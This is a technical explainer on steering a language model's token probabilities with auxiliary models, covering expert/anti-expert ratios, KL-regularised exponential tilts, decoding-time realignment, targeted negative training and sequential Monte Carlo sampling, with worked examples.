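# Reweighting a language model's outputs with a second model: methods, guarantees and limits

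## What does it mean to reweight one language model with another?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters its internal parameters, called weights. Reweighting leaves the weights of the model being adjusted, called the base model, unchanged. For each new piece of text, a program multiplies the base model's probabilities by factors taken from one or more other models and draws the next piece from the result.

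Researchers have used the technique to make text less toxic, to suppress memorised passages of copyrighted books, and to approximate a model that was never trained on certain data. It is attractive largely because retraining a large model without the unwanted material is prohibitively expensive, while the auxiliary models can be far smaller than the model they adjust.

### From logits to whole texts

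Language models read and write tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for each one. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing these by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

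Exponentials are always positive, so softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. A token's logit is therefore the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, and adding to that logit has the same effect as multiplying the token's probability and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one.

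The program writes a text by sampling a token, appending it and running the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a text with probability 0.18. The product shrinks quickly with length, so most papers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

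### The formula and a worked example

The general recipe uses two auxiliary models, an expert that models text with the wanted quality and an anti-expert that models text with the unwanted one:

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the program divides by the total. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gave the formula in this form for steering large models with small tuned ones. In logits, the program subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the base model's logits. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and α = 0 leaves the base model unchanged.

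Merchant and Levy (2025) use the same formula in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* to keep later knowledge out of financial forecasts. They note that when the two auxiliary models agree about a token, the ratio is near 1 and the base probability barely changes. The token's probability rises when the ratio is well above 1 and falls when it is well below 1. Much of what the auxiliary models have in common, including their shared weaknesses, cancels out.

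Suppose a restaurant review so far reads "The service was" and only three continuations are possible. The expert was trained on courteous reviews and the anti-expert on rude ones.

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | New, α = 1 | New, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

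At α = 1, the products are 0.167, 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 1.267, gives the new probabilities. The base model's least likely token, "fine", is now the most likely, even though the expert gives "slow" a higher probability. This happens because the anti-expert so rarely produces "fine" that it has the largest ratio of expert to anti-expert probability.

The probability of "awful" falls as α grows, but no finite α brings it to zero. Each unit of α multiplies the odds of "fine" against "awful" by nine, so at α = 5 "awful" still has a chance of about 1 in 25,000. A developer who wants a probability of exactly zero has to add a separate rule. Merchant and Levy also tested one such rule, which forbids the handful of tokens on which their two small models differ most.

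A large ratio can make a nonsensical token probable enough to compete with sensible ones. This may happen when the base model assigns the token a probability near zero and the anti-expert assigns it an even lower one. Liu and colleagues guard against this by first removing tokens that are unlikely under the base model, then applying the ratio only to the rest.

The idea is older than modern language models. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed combining several probability models by multiplying their outputs and renormalising, and credited earlier statistical work on "logarithmic opinion pools", which are weighted averages of experts' log probabilities. The more familiar way to combine models is a mixture, which averages the probabilities themselves. Unlike a mixture, a product can be sharper than any of the models in it, because an option needs reasonable support from every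 model to survive. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, gives the example of one expert that enforces agreement of tense in a sentence and another that enforces agreement between subject and verb. Their product favours sentences that satisfy both. Hinton adds in a footnote that a factor need not be a probability as long as it is positive, which allows a factor to be a ratio of two models.

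Hinton's main difficulty was computing the renormalising sum, which runs over every possible data item. Next-token reweighting avoids this difficulty because its sum covers only the vocabulary, but it returns when reweighting whole texts because the sum then runs over every possible text.

### Toward a model, away from one, or within a fixed distance

The simplest use is to move the output toward another model. If the base model also serves as the anti-expert, the formula becomes base × (expert / base)^α. At α = 1 this is the expert itself, smaller values blend the two models, and larger ones exaggerate the expert's differences from the base. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, write such combinations as sums in which a positive weight pulls the output toward a model and a negative weight pushes it away. In one of their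 examples, the expert is the base model with a prompt to write formally. The expert has a weight of 2 and the unprompted model a weight of −1, which is the formula above at α = 2. The resulting answer about pandas was much more formal than the one the prompt alone produced.

Moving away from a model requires only an anti-expert. Liu and colleagues test this by also using the base model as the expert. In the restaurant example at α = 1, the probability of "awful" falls from 0.5 to 0.37, compared with 0.13 when using the full pair. The probability of "slow" falls from 0.3 to 0.27, even though the expert would have favoured it, because the anti-expert only provides information about what to avoid.

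Staying within a fixed distance of a trusted model, the reference model, calls for a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For each token, take the logarithm of its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second (the log ratio), then average these log ratios over samples from the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

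For the reweighted distribution at α = 1 against the base model, the three terms are 0.132 × ln(0.132/0.5) ≈ −0.18, 0.395 × ln(0.395/0.3) ≈ 0.11 and 0.474 × ln(0.474/0.2) ≈ 0.41. They add up to 0.34 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions changes the total to 0.41 nats.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) defines max-divergence as the largest log ratio rather than the average. Here the largest is ln(0.474/0.2) = 0.86 nats, for "fine", so no token has become more than 2.37 times as likely as before. KL divergence and max-divergence can differ greatly when rare outputs become more likely. If a passage has one chance in a million under the reference model and one in a hundred under the adjusted model, and all other probabilities are scaled down by the same factor, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats while the max-divergence is 9.2. Near access-freeness,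 the copyright criterion of *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), can use either measure to limit how far a model may diverge from one trained without a given work.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit to generate text. Its base model was trained on material that may include copyrighted books, and its reference model only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the base model among all those within a set KL divergence of the reference model, called the divergence budget. The solution is base × (reference / base)^w, with w between 0 and 1. This is the general formula, except that the budget determines the exponent, which the method computes by numerical search at every token. If the base model is already within the budget, w is zero and the base model's probabilities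 don't change.

If the expert in the restaurant example is the reference model, the base model is 0.22 nats from it. Setting w to one half gives probabilities of about 0.33, 0.41 and 0.26, which are 0.05 nats from the expert, so a budget of 0.05 nats for this token would give almost exactly these probabilities. He and colleagues also built a version that limits max-divergence, which replaces the average-case bound with a worst-case one. It did better on fluency and worse on factual accuracy.

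### Why a prompt or a filter may not do

A prompt takes almost no effort, and a filter can block text outright, but a second model adds a separate number for every token in every context. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Their toxic model puts more weight on "her" than on "his" as the next word. No list of banned words would contain either word, but the choice between them largely determines whether the continuation is violent.

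Prompts have a different weakness. As Dekoninck and colleagues point out, ordinary language is vague about how much of a quality the writer wants. Naming a thing in order to forbid it can also make it more likely, so a model told "do not mention cats" may mention them. With α, developers can set the strength as a number, but the values have no natural meaning and have to be tuned by trial and error.

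He et al. compared the approaches on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, using six pairs of models. A method met their bar if it closed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the base model and the reference model. A system prompt telling the model not to reproduce copyrighted text hardly reduced copying, and with one base model, Qwen 2.5 72B, copying rose slightly. A filter that rejects any token completing a listed run of words met the bar for one of the six pairs. For that pair, 37 per cent of the factual claims in the filtered model's biographies were correct, compared with 53 per cent with Anchored Decoding. Unlike the reference model, the filter also requires access to the protected passages to build its list.

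Other results are more mixed. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for text at one of three reading levels and, in a separate test, at one of three degrees of politeness, with GPT-4o as the judge. The expert and anti-expert pair hit the target politeness 69 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a prompt. On reading level the pair managed 35 per cent, slightly below the prompt's 37 and close to guessing. Their own method, which uses no second model, beat both, with 85 per cent on reading level and 77 on politeness. It looks up each token in a fixed table of word statistics and adds a constant to the logits of the best-scoring candidates. Such a table may be enough for a quality that shows mainly in word choice, but it cannot give the same word a different score in a different sentence, as "her" in the example above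 would require.

Both comparisons used models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so they probably understate what a prompt can do with a modern chat model.

### What the method needs

The first requirement is access to the base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A service that returns only finished text provides no probabilities to reweight, and partial access restricts the method. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, the interface returned log probabilities for only the top 100 tokens, so they could adjust and sample from only those tokens.

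The models must also share a vocabulary, since a ratio makes sense only if both of its numbers refer to the same token. This rules out many pairs of models. For one set of tests, Merchant and Levy chose their small model because its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, matched that of the models under test. He et al. trained a new reference model of 1.8 billion parameters with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, but still only one of their six model pairs had matching tokenizers.

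The alternative is to convert every model to a smaller common unit, the byte, which has 256 possible values. Feeding a model text split into bytes does not work, because a model learns only one way of splitting any given string into tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with OLMo 2 1B. The model gives the token " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but it gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after the tokens "Hello" and " wor".

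Their method, ByteSampler, keeps a small tree of all the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, including those whose last token extends past the end of the text. It groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the model's probabilities in each group to get a next-byte distribution. The same formula can then combine any two models converted in this way. Hayase and colleagues used it for proxy-tuning, which applies the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions to a larger model. In their case, the larger model came from another family and had a different tokenizer.

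The conversion is exact except for the probability a model assigns to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. It reduces prediction quality only slightly. OLMo 2 needed 0.87 bits per character of English after conversion, compared with 0.85 when it worked in tokens. The conversion works for byte-pair encoding tokenizers, the most common kind, but not for Unigram or WordPiece tokenizers. It is also slower than working in tokens, because each byte takes a separate step and an English token spans about four bytes.

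Finally, every auxiliary model has to run at every token. Merchant and Levy estimate that a base model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, and that two auxiliary models of n parameters each raise this to 2(N + 2n). For the 27-billion-parameter model and two 4-billion-parameter models in their financial tests, that is an increase of about 30 per cent. A very small second model adds less computation. When He and colleagues paired a 70-billion-parameter model with their 1.8-billion-parameter one, the arithmetic increased by 2.6 per cent and generation ran about 1.1 times slower. The rest of the delay came from moving and combining the two sets of logits.

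Dekoninck and colleagues avoid some of the computation by adapting speculative sampling, in which a fast model drafts several tokens and a slower one checks them all in a single run. In their version, the slower models in a formula check drafts made without them, and the procedure resamples any token that fails. This leaves the output distribution unchanged and requires up to 64 per cent fewer model calls.

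## Which distribution is the ideal target?

The reweighting formula produces a new distribution, but whether that distribution is ideal depends on what it should achieve. The usual aims are for the outputs to score well on some measure of quality and for the adjusted model to stay close to the original model.

A score is any function that assigns a number to a text. It may be a simple rule, such as 1 for a text without curse words and 0 for a text with one. It may also come from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Here the starting model is also the standard of closeness, so the base model and the reference model are the same. The objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

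average score under P − β × KL(P‖reference)

P is the adjusted distribution over whole texts, and the positive number β sets how heavily divergence is penalised. At β = 2, each extra nat of divergence must raise the average score by at least two points to be worthwhile. Developers use the same objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well with a reward model while penalising it for diverging from the model it started as.

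### Deriving the exponential tilt

The distribution that maximises the objective is the exponential tilt:

tilt(x) = reference(x) × exp(score(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(x) × exp(score(x)/β) over every possible text x, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the tilt and rearranging gives

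score(x) = β × ln(tilt(x)/reference(x)) + β × ln Z

The next step is to average both sides over samples from any distribution P and subtract β × KL(P‖reference), which is β times the average of ln(P(x)/reference(x)). The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

average score − β × KL(P‖reference) = β × ln Z − β × KL(P‖tilt)

The term β × ln Z is the same for every P, so the best P is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the tilt. Because ln u is at most u − 1, the average of ln(tilt/P) under P is at most the sum of the tilt's probabilities minus the sum of P's, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The KL divergence is the negative of this average, so it is never negative. It is zero only when P and the tilt are identical, so the tilt is the unique best P.

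In the restaurant example, suppose "awful" scores 0, "slow" scores 1 and "fine" scores 2. The table shows the tilt at several values of β, with the untouched reference model in the first row.

| β | awful | slow | fine | Average score | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
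| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, the tilt has an objective value of 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. The unchanged reference model has a value of 0.70, and always writing "fine" gives 2 − 1.61 = 0.39.

The proof also shows exactly what is optimal about the tilt. If P has the same average score as the tilt, the last equation reduces to

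KL(P‖reference) = KL(tilt‖reference) + KL(P‖tilt)

So no other distribution can reach that average score with less divergence from the reference model. For example, probabilities of 0.325, 0 and 0.675 also give an average score of 1.35, but their divergence is 0.68 nats instead of 0.32.

This statement is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee anything about any single harmful output. The ideal distribution at β = 1 still produces "awful" 18 per cent of the time. An output that appears once in a million texts and scores 10 points below the rest lowers the average by only 0.00001.

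### The Bayesian reading and an objection to it

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the weight of new evidence and renormalises. The reference model is the prior, exp(score/β) is the weight of the evidence and the tilt is the posterior. At β = 1, the evidence in the restaurant example favours "fine" over "awful" by 7.39 to 1. With a smaller β, the same scores count as stronger evidence.

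Without the KL term, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have found that models trained this way lose fluency and variety in tasks from translation to code generation.

In the proof's equation, β × ln Z is fixed, so training the model to raise the objective is the same as reducing its KL divergence from the tilt. Statisticians call this variational inference, with the tilt as the posterior. Methods that adjust the output during generation can target the same posterior by sampling. Korbak and colleagues argue that choosing the target and reaching it are separate problems. A developer may pick the wrong target, or pick the right one and approximate it badly. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as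 β.

The objection is that closeness to the original distribution has no value of its own. If the score captures everything the developer cares about, the model should produce the best output every time, with no randomness. A developer who wants ten different answers can include variety in the score. On this view, the KL penalty is a stopgap that slows the model's drift toward outputs on which the reward model is unreliable.

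The case for the penalty is stronger when the score is incomplete and likely to remain so, because the reference model then carries information about good text that the score lacks. A full distribution is also useful because it lets developers measure a model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor, as Korbak and colleagues point out. The best target therefore depends largely on what the model is for. A system that chooses actions may have little reason to imitate its starting distribution, but closeness is part of the goal when a developer wants to remove one behaviour and keep the rest.

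The two targets also need different amounts of data. Kang compares learning the best response with learning the whole tilted distribution, using a score fitted to people's choices between responses. In earlier guarantees for the whole distribution, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n comparisons. For the best response alone, Kang proves that the expected loss shrinks exponentially in n. The proof assumes that the set of candidate scores includes the true one and that the best response always beats every other by a fixed margin. In a simulation with six possible responses, the loss was close to zero well before round 100 of 200. But Kang chose a simulated problem with a clear margin, and open-ended writing often has many answers that are about equally good.

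### How a log ratio acts as a score

The rearranged formula in the proof expresses the score as β times the log ratio between the tilted model and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt rank. At β = 1 in the restaurant example, the log ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original scores lowered by 1.03. The log ratio between a tuned model and its untuned version can therefore be used as a scoring function.

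Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this an implicit reward model in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and credit the idea to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). This idea is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Training raises the log ratio of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and the unknown constant cancels in the comparison.

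The expert and anti-expert formula is also an exponential tilt. Base × (expert/anti-expert)^α equals base × exp(α × ln(expert/anti-expert)), so the score is the log ratio and β = 1/α. Among all distributions over whole texts with the same average log ratio, this one is the closest to the base model. Applying the ratio one token at a time only approximates it. The distribution is a useful target if the log ratio measures the quality the developer wants.

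Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute the score in an extra output layer. They built both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the same preference data. The implicit models relied more on surface features of the wording and were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

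An implicit score can rank answers correctly even when its own model cannot generate them. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log ratios ranked 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but the model failed to generate a single valid route. A log ratio measures how much an answer's probability has risen, so it can be high for an answer that is still very unlikely. A probability that rises a thousandfold from one in a trillion is still only one in a billion.

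### Getting every strength from one aligned model

Finding a good β normally means training a model at each candidate value. The implicit score offers a shortcut. Suppose a developer has one aligned model, tuned at β, and wants to know what tuning at β/λ would have produced. The ideal result is proportional to reference × exp(λ × score/β). Apart from a constant, exp(score/β) is the aligned model's probability divided by the reference model's, so

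ideal at β/λ ∝ reference × (aligned/reference)^λ = reference^(1−λ) × aligned^λ

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that models ideally aligned at different strengths are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and a single aligned model. A geometric mixture is a weighted average of the two models' log probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Their method, DeRa, is built on this result. For example, squaring the ratios in the β = 1 row of the table and renormalising gives the β = 0.5 row exactly.

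This is the earlier formula with the base model as its own anti-expert. The exponent λ, which otherwise has no natural unit, now has one because setting λ = 2 halves the penalty on divergence. The result extends to several scores. If each score has its own aligned model, the ideal distribution for any weighted sum of the scores is a product of those models and the reference model, each raised to a suitable power.

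The proof assumes that training has found the exact tilt. Real training only approximates it, so Liu, Guo and colleagues compared DeRa with retrained models. On summaries of Reddit posts, they started from a model tuned at β = 0.1 and tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10. A larger language model judged the summaries. DeRa's results were generally close to those of the retrained models. Both sets of results showed that the original model had been kept too close to its reference and that values of λ above 1 gave better summaries. They also measured how often each model gave a higher average log probability per token to the summary people preferred. The results on this measure were less favourable, and the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as λ grew.

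Large values of λ can also damage the text. In another test, a model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding any claims. At λ = 0.011 it invented extra arguments, and at λ = 2 the example answer kept to the list. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. DeRa runs two models at every token, which doubles the time and memory needed for generation. Its developers suggest using it to find a promising λ and then retraining once at that value.

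### Forbidding outputs with the least change

Sometimes the requirement is absolute, as with a chatbot that must never swear. Korbak and colleagues represent this with a factor of 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for unacceptable ones. Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by this factor and renormalising gives the model's distribution conditioned on the output being acceptable. If the rule forbids "awful", the probability of "slow" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of "fine" from 0.2 to 0.4, so their ratio stays the same.

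*Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) defines a minimal targeted update as the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all those that give unwanted outputs zero probability. The solution is the conditional distribution above. The paper uses KL(new‖original) because KL(original‖new) is infinite whenever the new model gives zero probability to something the original could produce.

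Removing unwanted outputs with total probability *p* makes every remaining output 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely. The log ratio of new to old probability is the same for all of these outputs, so the KL divergence and the max-divergence are both −ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.01 nats for removing behaviour that occurs 1 per cent of the time, and 0.69 nats for removing "awful".

Conditioning is also the limit of a tilt as β approaches zero. If acceptable texts score 1 and all others score 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of an unacceptable text by e^(−1/β), which approaches zero with β. At β = 0.1, an initial probability of 1 per cent falls to about one in 2 million. The acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities because they all have the same score. Without the KL term, every distribution over acceptable texts is equally good, including one that always produces the same sentence.

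A program can sample exactly from this target by discarding each unacceptable text and drawing again, if it can recognise all unacceptable texts. Zhang and colleagues instead train a new model towards this target. Their method, Targeted Negative Training, labels unwanted tokens in the original model's outputs. At each labelled position, the new model learns to match the original's next-token probabilities with the unwanted token set to zero and the others rescaled. At all other positions, it learns to match the original's probabilities unchanged. Older training losses lower the probability of unwanted tokens without specifying which tokens should gain it.

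They tested several versions on a model with 220 million parameters that wrote replies to online comments. One version cut the share of replies flagged as toxic from 8.18 to 1.04 per cent, and its replies scored 60 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. The better of two older losses left 1.68 per cent flagged, with an overlap of 37, and produced a stray "??" 1,122 times, compared with 3 for the new method. On news summaries, the new method reduced the share with made-up content from 21.3 to 3.7 per cent. An older loss did slightly better on both made-up content and word overlap but produced more stray characters. In each task, an automatic detector supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so the reductions apply only to what the detector could catch. The target was zero flagged outputs, and none of the trained models reached it even by the detector's count.

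### What remains possible after a finite tilt

When the scores are finite and β is above zero, a tilt weights each text's reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive. The same texts are therefore possible under the tilted distribution as under the reference model.

Kang shows how far the probabilities can move when every score lies between −B and B. Writing η for 1/β, the strength of the tilt:

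1. The factor exp(η × score) lies between e^(−ηB) and e^(ηB).
2. Z is the average of this factor under the reference model, so it lies in the same range.
3. Each probability changes by the factor divided by Z, which lies between e^(−2ηB) and e^(2ηB).

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time and ηB = 3. The smallest possible multiplier is e^(−6), or about 0.0025, so the tilted model still gives that answer at least about 25 times in a million queries. The bound is nearly exact in the most favourable case for the developer, when the harmful answer has the lowest possible score and everything else has the highest. If the scores separate good answers from bad ones less cleanly, the tilted model gives the harmful answer more often.

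To reduce the same answer's probability to one in a billion, ηB would have to be at least 8. A developer can raise ηB that far by lowering β, but this also magnifies every other difference in score and moves the model further from its reference.

The numerical floor is weaker when the score is a log ratio between two models. Log ratios add up over the tokens of a text, so B can grow with length and the floor may become too small to matter. Ruling an output out completely still requires a score of minus infinity. The zero in a conditioning rule is equivalent to that score, but it applies only to outputs that the rule identifies.

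## Does adjusting each token give the intended distribution over whole texts?

The exponential tilt and the conditional distribution assign probabilities to whole texts, but in practice a program applies the rule or the ratio one token at a time. This usually produces a different distribution over whole texts from the intended one, because rescaling the probabilities at one token doesn't account for how much good or bad text could follow it.

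*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. Exactly one digit must be 1. The model gives the acceptable sequences 001, 010 and 100 the same probability, so the conditional distribution gives them 1/3 each.

Token-by-token decoding blocks a digit only if no acceptable sequence can result from it. Either first digit can lead to an acceptable sequence, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the remaining digits must both be 0, so 100 receives probability 1/2. After a 0, the second digit can be 0 or 1, so 001 and 010 receive 1/4 each. Every output obeys the rule, but 100 appears twice as often as each of the others, when all three should be equally likely.

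Ratios between models cause the same problem. In the restaurant example, the program divided by 1.267, the sum of the products at that token. Whole-text reweighting divides every text by the same total, whereas token-by-token reweighting divides each text by the totals at its own tokens. Suppose two possible first tokens, A and B, each have an adjusted probability of one half, and the next total is 1.267 after A and 1 after B. Whole-text reweighting would choose A 56 per cent of the time, but token-by-token reweighting chooses it 50 per cent of the time. The two methods agree if the totals never vary, as when α = 1 and the base model is also the anti-expert.

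The gap can grow with text length. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied two common rules for dropping unlikely tokens in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-π keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least π. They prove that for some models the KL divergence between the local and global versions of each rule grows in proportion to the maximum text length. They also prove an upper limit, which is about 54 nats for π = 0.9 and 512 tokens. In the three-digit example the divergence is only 0.057 nats. Limits on divergence at each token, such as those in Anchored Decoding, add up to a limit for the whole text, but the resulting distribution isn't necessarily the best one within that limit.

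### Weighting each token by what can follow it

The fix is to multiply each token's probability by the expected weight of the finished text if the base model continues from that token. A finished text's weight is exp(score/β) for a tilt, and 1 or 0 for a rule.

After a first digit of 0, two of the four endings are acceptable, so the expected weight is 1/2. After a 1, one of the four is acceptable, so the expected weight is 1/4. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. The 2/3 then splits evenly between 001 and 010, so all three sequences have the correct probability of 1/3.

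Writing V for the expected weight of a prefix, meaning the text so far, the exact rule is

new token probability = base token probability × V(prefix with the token) / V(prefix)

These probabilities sum to one because V(prefix) is the average of the V values one token later. Multiplying them over a whole text cancels each V in a numerator with the next denominator, leaving the text's base probability times its weight, divided by the V of the empty prefix. The V of the empty prefix is the average weight of all texts, which is the constant Z in the exponential tilt.

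V is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ways to write the next ten. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) prove that no fast method works in every case, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. They construct a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. Under the conditional distribution, a puzzle has a positive probability only if it can be solved. A next-token model that matched this distribution exactly would therefore provide a quick way to tell which puzzles have solutions, which would contradict the conjecture. Practical methods have to approximate V or avoid using it.

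### Learning the values of prefixes

A neural network can learn to estimate V from examples. Mudgal and colleagues (2023) call such a network a prefix scorer in their method, Controlled Decoding. The base model writes many texts, and the network learns to predict each text's final score from its prefixes by minimising the squared error. The average score minimises this error, so a well-trained scorer approximates the expected final score for each prefix. The scorer can also be trained to match its estimate for each prefix to the average of its estimates one token later.

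Controlled Decoding can keep the highest-scoring of K candidate continuations, or add the scores to the logits. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that always choosing the highest score does not sample from the whole-text target, even with perfect values. Adding V to the logits doesn't either, because it multiplies probabilities by e^V instead of V. The right quantity to add is log V. In the three-digit example, adding V would give first-digit probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 instead of 2/3 and 1/3.

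Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, prove how errors in ln V affect the output. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It is never more than 1, and in the three-digit example it is 1/6. If score/β always lies between −B and B, the total variation from the target is at most

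½ × e^(2B) × √(sum over steps of the mean squared error in ln V)

For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.5, B is 2 and the multiplier is about 27, so the square root must be below 0.04 for the bound to rule anything out. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 240 million. A real scorer may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the bound gives little assurance for strong tilts.

Zhao and colleagues measured the error of several scorers on a small model that writes children's stories. The target distribution favoured stories that a classifier rated as toxic. The model rarely writes such stories, so the experiment tested how well each method could sample rare outputs. A scorer trained to predict the classifier's verdict from each prefix gave an output distribution with a KL divergence of 3.24 nats from the target. A scorer trained to match its own estimates one token later gave 1.52 nats.

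The paper's own training method, contrastive twist learning, reached 1.11 nats. It raises the scores of prefixes taken from approximate samples of the target and lowers those of prefixes that the current estimates rate too highly. Fine-tuning the model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did slightly better, at 0.98. With the two distributions swapped, which gives a heavier penalty for missing parts of the target, the contrastive method scored 1.07 and fine-tuning 1.32.

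All the methods did much worse when the model had to write 15 tokens leading to a given 10-token ending. The best of them, another form of fine-tuning, was 13 nats from the target, and the contrastive scorer was 24 nats away. A prefix scorer requires running only one more network at each token, but its errors go uncorrected unless the program also checks the finished text.

### Correcting errors with many partial texts

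Sequential Monte Carlo reduces these errors by writing several texts at once. Zhao and colleagues call the estimates of V "twist functions", and their version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Extend each of K partial texts by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the base model.
2. Weight each partial text by the base probability of its new token divided by the proposal probability, times the estimated V of the new prefix divided by that of the old one.
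3. Draw K partial texts from this set in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, so promising ones multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Repeat until the texts are complete, using each text's actual weight instead of an estimate at the last token.

With 1,000 copies of the three-digit model, about 500 would start with 0 and 500 with 1. The correct weight is twice as large for texts starting with 0, so the first redraw would leave about 667 texts starting with 0 and 333 starting with 1.

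The output approaches the target as K grows, even if the estimates of V are poor, because the final step uses the actual weights. Poor estimates require a larger K. Multiplying the average weights from each step also gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average for any K. With one exact sample from the target, Zhao and colleagues can bound ln Z from above as well as from below. The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences between the output and the target in both directions. A small gap therefore shows that the sampling is accurate, a check that a prefix scorer alone cannot provide.

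The main drawback is having to run the model on K texts to get one reliable sample. In a stricter version of the story test, drawing from the base model and discarding failures could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Sequential Monte Carlo with the base model as its proposal came close to exact sampling once K was large enough. Building the learned values into the proposal achieved the same accuracy with a K orders of magnitude smaller. With that proposal, redrawing the partial texts made no visible difference, so most of the benefit in this test came from the learned values.

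For some rules, the program can look ahead without a neural network. Dang and colleagues use rules that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that reads tokens one at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the text if it finishes in an approved state. Their first method, globally constrained decoding, works backwards from the token limit to find which states can still reach an approved one, then blocks every token that leads anywhere else. Ordinary blocking lacks this check, so a model writing structured data may keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. In tests where Llama 3.1 8B wrote calls to software functions in JSON format, ordinary blocking with 16 partial texts satisfied the rule 95.4 per cent of the time, and the new method 100 per cent.

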